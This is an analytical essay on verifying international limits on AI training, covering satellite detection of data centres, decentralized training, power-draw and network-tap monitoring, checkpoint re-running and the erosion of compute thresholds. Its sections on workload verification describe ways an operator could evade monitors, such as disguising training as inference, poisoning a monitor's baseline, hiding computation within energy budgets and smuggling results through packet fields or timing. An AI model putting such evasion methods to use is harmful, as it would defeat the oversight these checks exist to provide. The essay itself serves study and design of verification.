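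Remote sensing produces a list of possible data centers, which someone then has to visit. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA uses satellite images to check what states have declared and to plan its inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also says images will probably be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. It adds that suppliers' records could help, since a data center has many specialized parts besides its chips.

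### How small a site satellites can reveal

Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size this kind of search stops working. They divide verification into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing every newly made chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are still unmonitored. A lower threshold makes all three more expensive, but they conclude that only the search for hidden chips becomes intractable.

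Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored data center whose activity they cannot explain, and they can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. They cannot do either to a site that nobody has found. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed concentrate on monitoring known chips and give less attention to finding hidden ones.

If every new chip were tracked, the search would at least be limited to hidden chips made before the treaty, which would gradually become obsolete.

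How much a data center stands out depends mostly on its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs large water-cooled chillers or rows of tall cooling towers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square meters. A row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reveal most sites of this size. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would give off ten times as much heat and be even easier to find.

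At 1,000 H100-equivalents the heat falls to about 1 MW, and the owner can use air-cooled chillers, which are long metal boxes on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same boxes. At 100 H100-equivalents, all the computers fit in a 12-meter container cooled by a type of air conditioner found on 43% of American commercial buildings, and nothing on the outside shows that the site is a data center. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load but could not tell from its electricity records that the load came from AI. A 100 kW load would not stand out, because millions of commercial customers have similar ones.

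The evidence for a detection limit near 10 MW comes from a single project. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites are weak evidence of where the limit lies. An 8 MW site might be easy to spot, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public does. Clymer's test also doesn't show how many warehouses and factories the classifier would flag by mistake in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that his work shows detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents but does not show that it is impossible below that.

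The number of candidates also grows as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The figure for large sites is probably too low, because it leaves out some company-owned and Chinese facilities, and construction has boomed since. One commercial database now lists more than 13,000 facilities of all kinds, and Bordelon, of Princeton University's library, describes it as the most comprehensive. An inspectorate could plausibly visit one or two thousand large sites, but not every building with a 0.1 MW electricity supply.

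All these results depend on nobody trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They call this range highly uncertain. They also don't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. This is a serious omission here, because a government can get utility records and building permits much more easily at home than from a rival.

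A cyber weapons program does not become easy to find as it grows, because an office with five hundred programmers looks like any other office. An AI site with 100 H100-equivalents is almost as inconspicuous, so AI sites are easier to find than cyber programs only at larger sizes.

### Where the proposed limits fall

Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review set numerical thresholds. The strictest is the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The others, all from 2025, are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Some limit the total computation in a training run, and some also limit processing speed. A speed limit converts directly into a number of chips, since one H100-equivalent performs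 about 10^15 operations a second.

| Proposal | Training run: banned above | Training run: licensed or monitored above | Speed: banned above | Speed: licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft treaty on superintelligence** | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| **Al Ramiah and colleagues** | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| **Miotti and colleagues** | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100 H100-equivalents |
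| **Aguirre** | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents |

The draft treaty also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, which is further training of a finished model.

To compare these limits with what satellites can reveal, one has to convert chips and days into FLOP:

total FLOP = number of H100-equivalents × 10^15 per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. At 40%, 10,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3×10^25 FLOP. A thousand perform about 3×10^24. The same formula gives the time each size of site would need to reach the proposed caps:

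| H100-equivalents | Revealed by satellite, if not concealed | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | Yes | 3×10^26 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| **10,000** | Mostly | 3×10^25 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| **1,000** | Unlikely | 3×10^24 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| **100** | No | 3×10^23 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

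A state would need to run about 80,000 H100-equivalents continuously to exceed 10^27 FLOP within a year, which would take a site far larger than the smallest that satellites reliably reveal. Exceeding 10^24 would take a thousand running for a month, and a site that size is far too small to detect reliably by satellite. The 10^25 cap is also too low to enforce by satellite, because a violator could reach it in under a year with a thousand H100-equivalents. If the main concern is cheating at one site for a year, the lowest cap that could be enforced with satellites alone is around 10^26.

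The compute caps that are easiest to check are also the least restrictive. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, so a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have allowed it. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would rule out models far smaller than those already in use, and satellites could not detect violations.

A recent project shows how little hardware 10^24 FLOP requires. On November 5, 2026, the organization Open Athena finished pretraining a model with 535 billion parameters, only 23 billion of which are active for each token (a short piece of text). Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and planned to train for about 80 days on 18 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the total was 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5×10^24 FLOP,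 which is two and a half times the draft treaty's cap.

*Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports that the team's utilization was 21.5%, about half the figure in the worked example. The total compute, the training time and this utilization imply that the cluster had a peak capacity of roughly 1,700 H100-equivalents, which would draw less than 2 MW at a kilowatt each. Nobody had to search for this run, because Open Athena streams its big runs live online. But a secret run on the same hardware would be well below the size at which Clymer's classifier succeeded. It could also take up one corner of a commercial data center, where satellites would show the building but not the project.

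Very large sites are easy to find, but knowing where they are doesn't show whether they comply with a cap on training compute. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could perform 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4 took roughly 2×10^25 FLOP, so the site could break a 10^25 FLOP cap in less than a day.

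The draft treaty relies on chip tracking, not satellites, to verify its low limits. Its monitoring threshold is 16 H100s, about two ordinary AI servers, and a cluster that size would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. To get there sooner, an evader would have to assemble many times more chips than the threshold allows, and the register would have to be good enough to reveal that those chips were missing.

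### More computing from the same power

The 10 MW limit is based on cooling equipment, so a site at that limit can do more computation as newer chips produce less heat for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site now has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt and projects almost 2,300 per megawatt by the third quarter of 2028 (904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW). A 10 MW site with the projected mix of chips could perform about 7×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the figure in the worked example.

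Individual chips are improving at a similar rate. Nvidia reports that its GB300 chips each averaged 1,648 trillion operations a second while training a large model, compared with 606 trillion in earlier results for the GB200. These are the manufacturer's best results, and Open Athena's run on the GB200 averaged only about 470 trillion. Newer chips also usually draw more power. Even so, a violator would have to hide fewer chips as they improve.

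Better chips help a hidden site only if it can get them. Under a treaty that tracked all new production, a violator would have to use chips it had set aside before the treaty began, so the most computing that satellites could miss would stay roughly constant. If the tracking failed, inspectors looking for 10 MW sites would miss more computing every year as chips improved. Separately, the amount of compute needed to reach a given capability is falling, which would make each undetected site more dangerous.

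### Training across many sites

Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Leading companies are interested in this because one site may not have enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would still average more than 800 MW, so dividing the run this way would not hide it.

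Small sites are more of a worry, though until recently slow connections made training across them impractical. In ordinary training, the chips process a batch of text, then exchange their changes to the model's weights before starting the next. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. A method called DiLoCo greatly reduces the traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 batches before the sites combine their changes, with only a small loss of quality. Developers can also compress the changes before sending them. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported a version that works at ordinary internet speeds, does not make fast sites wait for slow ones, and can mix different generations of chips in one run.

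The largest decentralized training run of 2026, by computation, is probably the one in *Covenant-72B* (2026). Independent participants, who could join and leave freely, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over standard internet links. They compressed the model updates they exchanged more than 146-fold. The run used about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about half the draft treaty's cap and a thousandth of the largest known run. Each participant used eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together have slightly more capacity than 16 H100s, so the draft treaty would require monitoring of even a single participant, although no satellite could find one.

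In *Orion-100B*, Cruz claims the record for a later run, which trained a 100-billion-parameter model at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data center. The record is for model size, not computation. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the run used 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centers. The chips have the combined capacity of about 15 H100s and, at the 30% utilization Cruz gives, would need about seven years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

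A government that owned all the sites could do much better than a network of strangers. Epoch AI reports that training at eight sites instead of one reduces performance as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. Eight sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would perform about 2.5×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, equivalent to about 1.7×10^25 at a single site. That would break the 10^25 cap, and satellites would probably miss all eight sites.

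The same approach is much less practical at 10^27. Even with no loss of efficiency, it would take about 80 such sites a full year. If the loss keeps growing at the rate Epoch AI extrapolates, matching a single-site run of that size would take more than 200 sites and over 200,000 H100-equivalents. That is still fewer chips than the million or so that might be unaccounted for today. But the violator would have to supply, staff and hide 200 separate sites, and inspectors who found one would know to look for others.

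Internet training may eventually reach this scale without any government behind it. Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the leading companies' runs. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because the networks would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware. One precedent is folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, it had enough computing power for a run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is far below the frontier but above the two lower caps. *Covenant-72B* does not continue the twentyfold trend, since its total is within the range Epoch AI had given for earlier runs.

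Open networks of this kind are at least easy to observe, because an inspector can join one. For secret projects spread across many small sites, inspectors would need evidence that does not depend on a building's size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblower programs and records of who has held each chip could still work if a state split its AI development among small clusters. Splitting a project may even make whistleblowing more likely, since more sites usually mean more staff who know about it. Cyber inspectors have less evidence here too, because an exploit has few potential witnesses and no shipments to trace.

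## Checking what known chips are used for, and what the check reveals

Inspectors who have found a data center and counted its chips still don't know whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. A cloth wiped over uranium enrichment equipment can pick up particles from work that ended long ago, but a computation leaves no such residue because the next job overwrites the chip's memory. Inspectors therefore need records made while the chips were running, or a way to reproduce the work afterwards.

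Researchers call this workload verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, separates two jobs at a known site. Inspectors have to check that the operator's account of its declared work is true and that the work obeys the rules. They also have to check that the chips did nothing else. The plan has six layers of evidence:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
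|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Logs that each chip makes of its own activity | Rivals would have to trust the chip's suppliers |
| **Network taps** | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Physical sensors** | Power use and similar measurements, compared with declared work | The analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| **Whistleblower programs** | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
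| **Interviews** | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties cannot easily check it |

Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a state that cheats would have to defeat every layer in place. States would need little preparation to set up the three layers that rely on people, but it is unclear how well those layers would work. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

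### Re-running parts of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, describes the best-known technical method. While a chip works, its built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. The chip can store the snapshot as a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the snapshot changes but does not reveal its contents. The developer keeps a fuller record of the training run, including the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints.

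Inspectors later choose chips at random, read their snapshots and ask the developer which declared run each snapshot came from. To test the answer, they start from one checkpoint, repeat the training on computers they trust, and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint. They need to repeat only a few of the segments between checkpoints, because the developer cannot know which ones the inspectors will choose.

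Choosing chips at random also keeps the number of inspected chips small. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a secret run. A random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one from the secret run. The same sample size would be enough if the site had a million chips and used 10,000 of them for the secret run.

The method has several unsolved problems. The snapshots come from chips that the operator controls, so the operator might forge them. A developer might also invent data and code that it never used but that reproduce the right checkpoints, and Baker and colleagues list tests for such forgeries among the open research problems. Even an honest repeat may not match exactly, because chips round decimal numbers, which makes the result depend slightly on the order of the additions. Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust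 AI compute verification* cites Verde, a system that fixes the order and gets identical results on several kinds of Nvidia chip.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version of the idea for commercial customers. Its system, AFTUNE, divides a model into blocks of layers and records the values passing between them, along with their hashes. A customer can pick a block, recompute it inside secure hardware and compare the results with the record, without repeating the whole calculation. This works for fine-tuning and inference. But the customer has to trust the maker of the secure hardware, and a rival government might not.

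Re-running also proves only that declared work took place. An operator could truthfully declare a permitted run on half its chips, pass every test, and train a banned model on the other half. Cyber inspection fails for the same reason, because inspectors can't tell whether a correct declaration is also complete. At a known data center, though, they can try to check this by accounting for everything the chips did.

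### Reading the power supply

An electricity meter can supply evidence that doesn't pass through the operator's chips or software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. Training stands out mainly because the chip's periodic updates to the model's weights cause brief, deep dips in power.

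They then tried four ways to disguise training as inference. The program caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. The fourth was to train a small set of added weights and hide the updates in a stream of inference. The program caught this only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, but an extra rule that checks for the dip raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

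Inspectors cannot anticipate every disguise, so *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of banned work. Inspectors record what the permitted work looks like on the operator's own chip and flag anything different. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

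The operator can defeat this method by tampering with the baseline. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden run. It also raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the baseline recordings as closely as the later monitoring. The tests used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and did not include an opponent who adjusted the disguise after studying the monitor.

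Putting a probe on every chip at a site with 100,000 chips would take a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter on the building's supply could detect. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

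In simulations, a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% rate of false alarms. The best disguise was drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of the runs. Small test models trained with this disguise also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. These results are encouraging, but nobody has confirmed them at a real facility, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm.

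Both methods detect whether training is going on, which would be enough for a treaty that banned all training at a site. To enforce a compute threshold, inspectors need to know how much computation ran, and power readings are much worse at measuring this. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy for one operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, the chip's voltage and where the data is stored. The operator controls these factors, and a power meter doesn't measure them.

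A cheat can therefore run the declared work as cheaply as possible, let the inspector assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. The most computation the energy budget allows the cheat to hide is:

hidden operations = (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty about other energy use) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The range is the highest plausible energy use minus the lowest. Hidden work must also fit into the chips' spare time. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips suggest that, in the worst case, hidden work could reach 1.16 times everything the chips could have computed in the declared number format. This can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler format, in which an A100 runs twice as fast. A less extreme schedule, designed to keep total energy use looking normal, could still hide at least 41% of capacity.

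Additional checks, such as re-running the declared work under the same conditions, narrow the range. With every restriction the researchers considered, the figure fell to 5.9%, which is still a lot of computation at a large site. If the same percentages applied to 100,000 H100-equivalents over 90 days, an operator could hide about 3×10^26 operations if a power meter were the only check, or about 5×10^25 under the strictest conditions. The hidden computation over that period would be below a cap of 10^27 FLOP but would exceed a cap of 10^25 even under the strictest conditions. This comparison is rough because hidden operations in a simple format may be less useful for training.

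### Recording the traffic

Network taps could give a more exact record. Cankaya's draft and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors put a tap on every cable between the chips and the outside world. The tap computes hashes of all the traffic and sends the inspecting state only those hashes.
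2. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator recomputes the hashes and confirms that no secrets have left with them.
3. The operator stores the original traffic on site, with a list of what each part contains.
4. The inspecting state later picks hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching originals into a sealed computing room at the site.
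5. In the room, each side's own computers check the originals against the hashes, re-run the calculation and test whether it was permitted. Only a short verdict in an agreed format leaves the room, and only if both sides' computers agree.

The operator cannot change past data undetected, because altered data would no longer match its hash. The room also guards against a faked rerun, because the machine that does the heavy calculation never receives the operator's claimed answer and can give the right result only by computing it.

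If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 3,200 checks, this method has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of the records, however many there are. If each record represented the same amount of computation, 0.1% of 90 days' work at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 3×10^23 FLOP, less than a third of the strictest cap. This method is far more precise than measuring power.

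But the taps check only what crosses the boundary. Cankaya and colleagues say their design would prevent an operator from secretly sending out the results of a hidden run, but would not directly prevent the run. The operator might hide the results in unused fields of network messages or in the timing of the signals, so the device rewrites those fields and changes the timing. Someone could also carry the weights out on a storage drive, so the draft assumes guards, cameras and continuous control of who enters. Observing the training would require a perimeter around the whole cluster or additional taps on its internal network.

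Inspectors would also have to determine whether a failed check came from cheating, a faulty chip or a bug in their own software. They would know from the start who owns a monitored data center, whereas under a cyber treaty the victim often has to work out who attacked. The parties would still have to agree beforehand on how to investigate failed checks, or operators could blame every violation on a malfunction.

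### Trusted chips and mathematical proofs

It would be simpler for the chips to report what they compute. Many already have a secure startup feature that blocks unauthorized software, and some can protect a calculation from the computer's owner. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any layer. Commercial tracking is much more limited so far. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that Nvidia's location tool is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too imprecise to tell two neighboring data centers apart.

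For a treaty, the greater obstacle is that each side has to trust the chip's design and manufacture. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which adds no circuits and is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya's draft, nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft therefore proposes that each side use its own computers and that the two sides agree only on simple optical parts, such as splitters made of fused glass, that both can inspect.

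A mathematical proof might remove the need for trusted hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development.

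Such a proof doesn't cover most of what a treaty needs. It can show that an approved model gave a particular answer, but not that the neighboring chips were idle. Kimpson and colleagues also cite research in which a "hollow" model passed an earlier kind of inference proof using little computation. An inspector would have to combine proofs with power readings, taps or some other account of all the chips.

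### How soon inspectors could use these methods

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose installing simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centers and building another data center that both sides have verified. That facility would do the sensitive analysis, so neither state would have to hand its data to the other's computers. Harack and colleagues think states could have this in place within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are less hopeful about mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons, where they expect severe political resistance to detailed rules.

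The idea now has support in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other authors, discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Inspections would presumably count as oversight, cryptography as proof, and taps or chip features as infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research and testing.

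Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo works on these tools and has an interest in their funding, but some of the best evidence comes from its equipment. Both H200 experiments used a chip it hosts.

The 2026 work has moved the field from proposals to tests of components, but the power results come from single chips or simulations, and the traffic recorder is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, plus inexpensive parts. The draft's target for a complete system is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Nobody has yet run a complete system in a working data center against a skilled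 opponent, so these figures are untested.

States could pause training before the verification tools are ready by switching the chips off. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers turn back on. A shutdown is easy to verify, because an idle site gives off little heat and inspectors can disconnect and seal its power supply. Checking it also reveals almost nothing about what the chips had been doing. But a shutdown would stop every permitted use along with the banned training, so governments would probably accept it only in an emergency.

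A possible next step is to allow inference but ban training at monitored sites. Inspectors could check compliance by re-running samples of the work. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in this approach but warns against relying on it alone. Limits on training are arguably harder to verify than a ban, but they would let some training continue. Inference-only rules also suit the power methods, which are better at recognizing training than at measuring its size.

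### What the checks reveal

Every method described so far gives the inspecting state some information about the host. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) starts from the trade-off between proving compliance and exposing weaknesses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. It is most severe when a state's own monitoring is not enough and it must send inspectors to sites where banned and permitted work happen side by side.

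An inspector who checks a compute threshold at a large data center could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its chips, where the bottlenecks are, and which buildings are used for military work. The operator's records might also show how a leading laboratory organizes its training runs, which is among its most valuable secrets.

Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Even under this agreement, he expects better analysis to make both detection and spying easier. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, hiring data and scientific papers, the reports might show when the next model is due. The inspected country also has to worry about what future AI systems could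 infer from data the inspectors have stored.

This fear can start a feedback loop. The host restricts the data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty at home use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires the access that worried the host. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and how much doubt to accept was a political judgment. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

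The loop is plausible, although Daley argues for it from nuclear history and has no measurements from AI monitoring. The argument is stronger when more information leaves the site. Better analysis can extract a lot from hourly power readings, but almost nothing from a hash or a one-word verdict. The loop is therefore a stronger argument against sharing detailed logs than against checks done in a sealed room.

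Daley's own remedy is "filterability," meaning that a monitoring channel should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Nuclear inspectors achieved something similar at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. From 1988, Americans stationed outside the gate could examine containers large enough to hold a banned missile but had no right to walk through the factory. For AI, Daley cites early work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that a whole system could do this against a hostile state.

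The sealed room is the most developed attempt at filterability. A program written by the inspecting state could read the host's data there and report only whether the host obeyed the rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) suggests that AI systems could do this kind of classification without leaking sensitive data. Such methods also have support outside the United States. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. That is true of some calculations, but no one has done it for everything a large data center computes.

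The check would still leak some information. The inspecting state could program its computer to signal one bit of information by giving a wrong verdict, so the draft limits how many faults the computer may report before an investigation starts. The operator would also have to keep an archive of its customers' conversations and its own research for months or years, which hackers and spies would want to steal. Cryptography would not stop guards and visiting inspectors from learning about the building, the staff and the site's reliability.

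Filterable checks can also be slow, and Daley warns that a system is little use if it detects a banned run only after someone has copied the model. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days, so inspectors who sampled its records once a month would detect a banned run too late. They would need a quick alarm, such as a power monitor, and could then re-run the suspicious work to identify it.

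### Whether the same checks would work for cyber weapons

Vaynman and Volpe objected that states could not tolerate the intrusive inspections needed when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Narrow technical checks weaken this objection considerably. Even if a data center served both banks and an army, an inspecting state could confirm that no banned training had taken place without seeing either one's data. The technology would be just as integrated across military and civilian uses as before, but each inspection would reveal less.

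Checking how chips are used still requires someone to define the banned activity in a form that a computer can test. A limit of 10^25 FLOP per run meets that requirement, as does a list of approved models, but a ban on helping the armed forces does not, because the same model can plan logistics for a supermarket or an invasion. Governments might also refuse taps in data centers that do military or intelligence work, and a treaty that exempted those data centers would leave an obvious place to cheat.

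In principle, a cyber inspector could use the same methods, since taps and a sealed room would protect a government's networks from exposure as well as they protect a laboratory's weights. The inspector's program could search the government's files for banned code and report only whether it found any. The government would not reveal its vulnerabilities, and the exploits it was allowed to keep would remain secret and usable. This would go further than existing cryptographic systems, which can prove facts about particular flaws or compare declared stockpiles.

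Banned code would still be hard to define, because defenders and attackers use many of the same programs. A treaty might list specific forbidden tools instead, but a programmer can rewrite a tool so that it no longer matches the list.

The greater difficulty with cyber weapons is knowing where to put the taps. Inspectors can surround a known cluster of chips with cameras and monitored cables, but programmers can write an exploit on laptops that don't connect to a monitored network until the attack. The methods could therefore solve much of the disclosure problem for cyber weapons, but inspectors still couldn't show that they had searched every relevant computer.

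## Cheaper training and the decay of compute thresholds

Governments want to limit what AI models can do, but they would set a treaty's limit in training FLOP because inspectors can measure that. Developers need less compute every year to reach the same capability, so even if inspectors could prove that nobody had exceeded the limit, someone might still have trained a dangerous model.

Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, although much of it comes from better data. Steven Byrnes (2026) gives a small example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2, an early language model. With the open-source program nanochat, it now costs $73, about 600 times less, to train a model that does equally well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes, who says he is not an expert in this area, guesses that cheaper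 hardware accounts for a factor of 6 and better methods and data for the remaining factor of 100.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model that developers can train below the threshold is harmless. Efficiency gains undermine both conditions. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls below the threshold, developers can first train it legally at a monitored site and eventually at a site too small to monitor.

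If efficiency improves at a steady rate, the compute needed for a given capability after *t* years is:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

Let C0 be the compute needed to train a given capability today, and let *g* be the factor by which that requirement falls each year. If *g* = 10, developers need a tenth as much compute as they did the year before. A threshold *T* stops covering the capability after log(C0/T) ÷ log(g) years. That time depends heavily on *g*, and estimates of *g* differ by more than a factor of ten.

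### How fast efficiency is improving

The best-known estimate, now mainly of historical interest, comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The study compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using a statistical model of how well each one predicted text given its size, training data and date. It estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance had halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly 3× a year. It covered only pretraining, the long first stage of training, not later stages such as training models to reason.

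A more recent figure of about 3× a year measures gains in inference, so it does not confirm the earlier estimate or belong in the formula above. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the price of running open models at a fixed benchmark score from 2024 to 2025, then divided out the fall in hardware prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the result as 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. Byrnes thinks most of the gain comes from distillation, in which a company uses a large model to train a small one that is cheap to run. The company still has to train the large model first.

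*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives much higher estimates. Scher asked how quickly later developers match an existing capability. For each of a series of scores on a broad index of AI ability, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16× a year on the median line and almost 60× a year in an average weighted toward the scores with the most data. As a check, he compared two Qwen models. The newer one came seven and a half months later and outperformed the older with about a tenth of the training compute.

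Some of the individual lines are hard to believe. The compute needed for one score fell about 30,000× a year, while for another it only halved. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that a method with such scattered results is unreliable, and that developers may have tuned newer models to the tests. But he agrees that 3× a year is too low an estimate of how fast the compute needed to catch up falls. For the following year, Scher forecast that the compute needed to match one efficient Chinese model would fall 20×, and Shah forecast about 13×.

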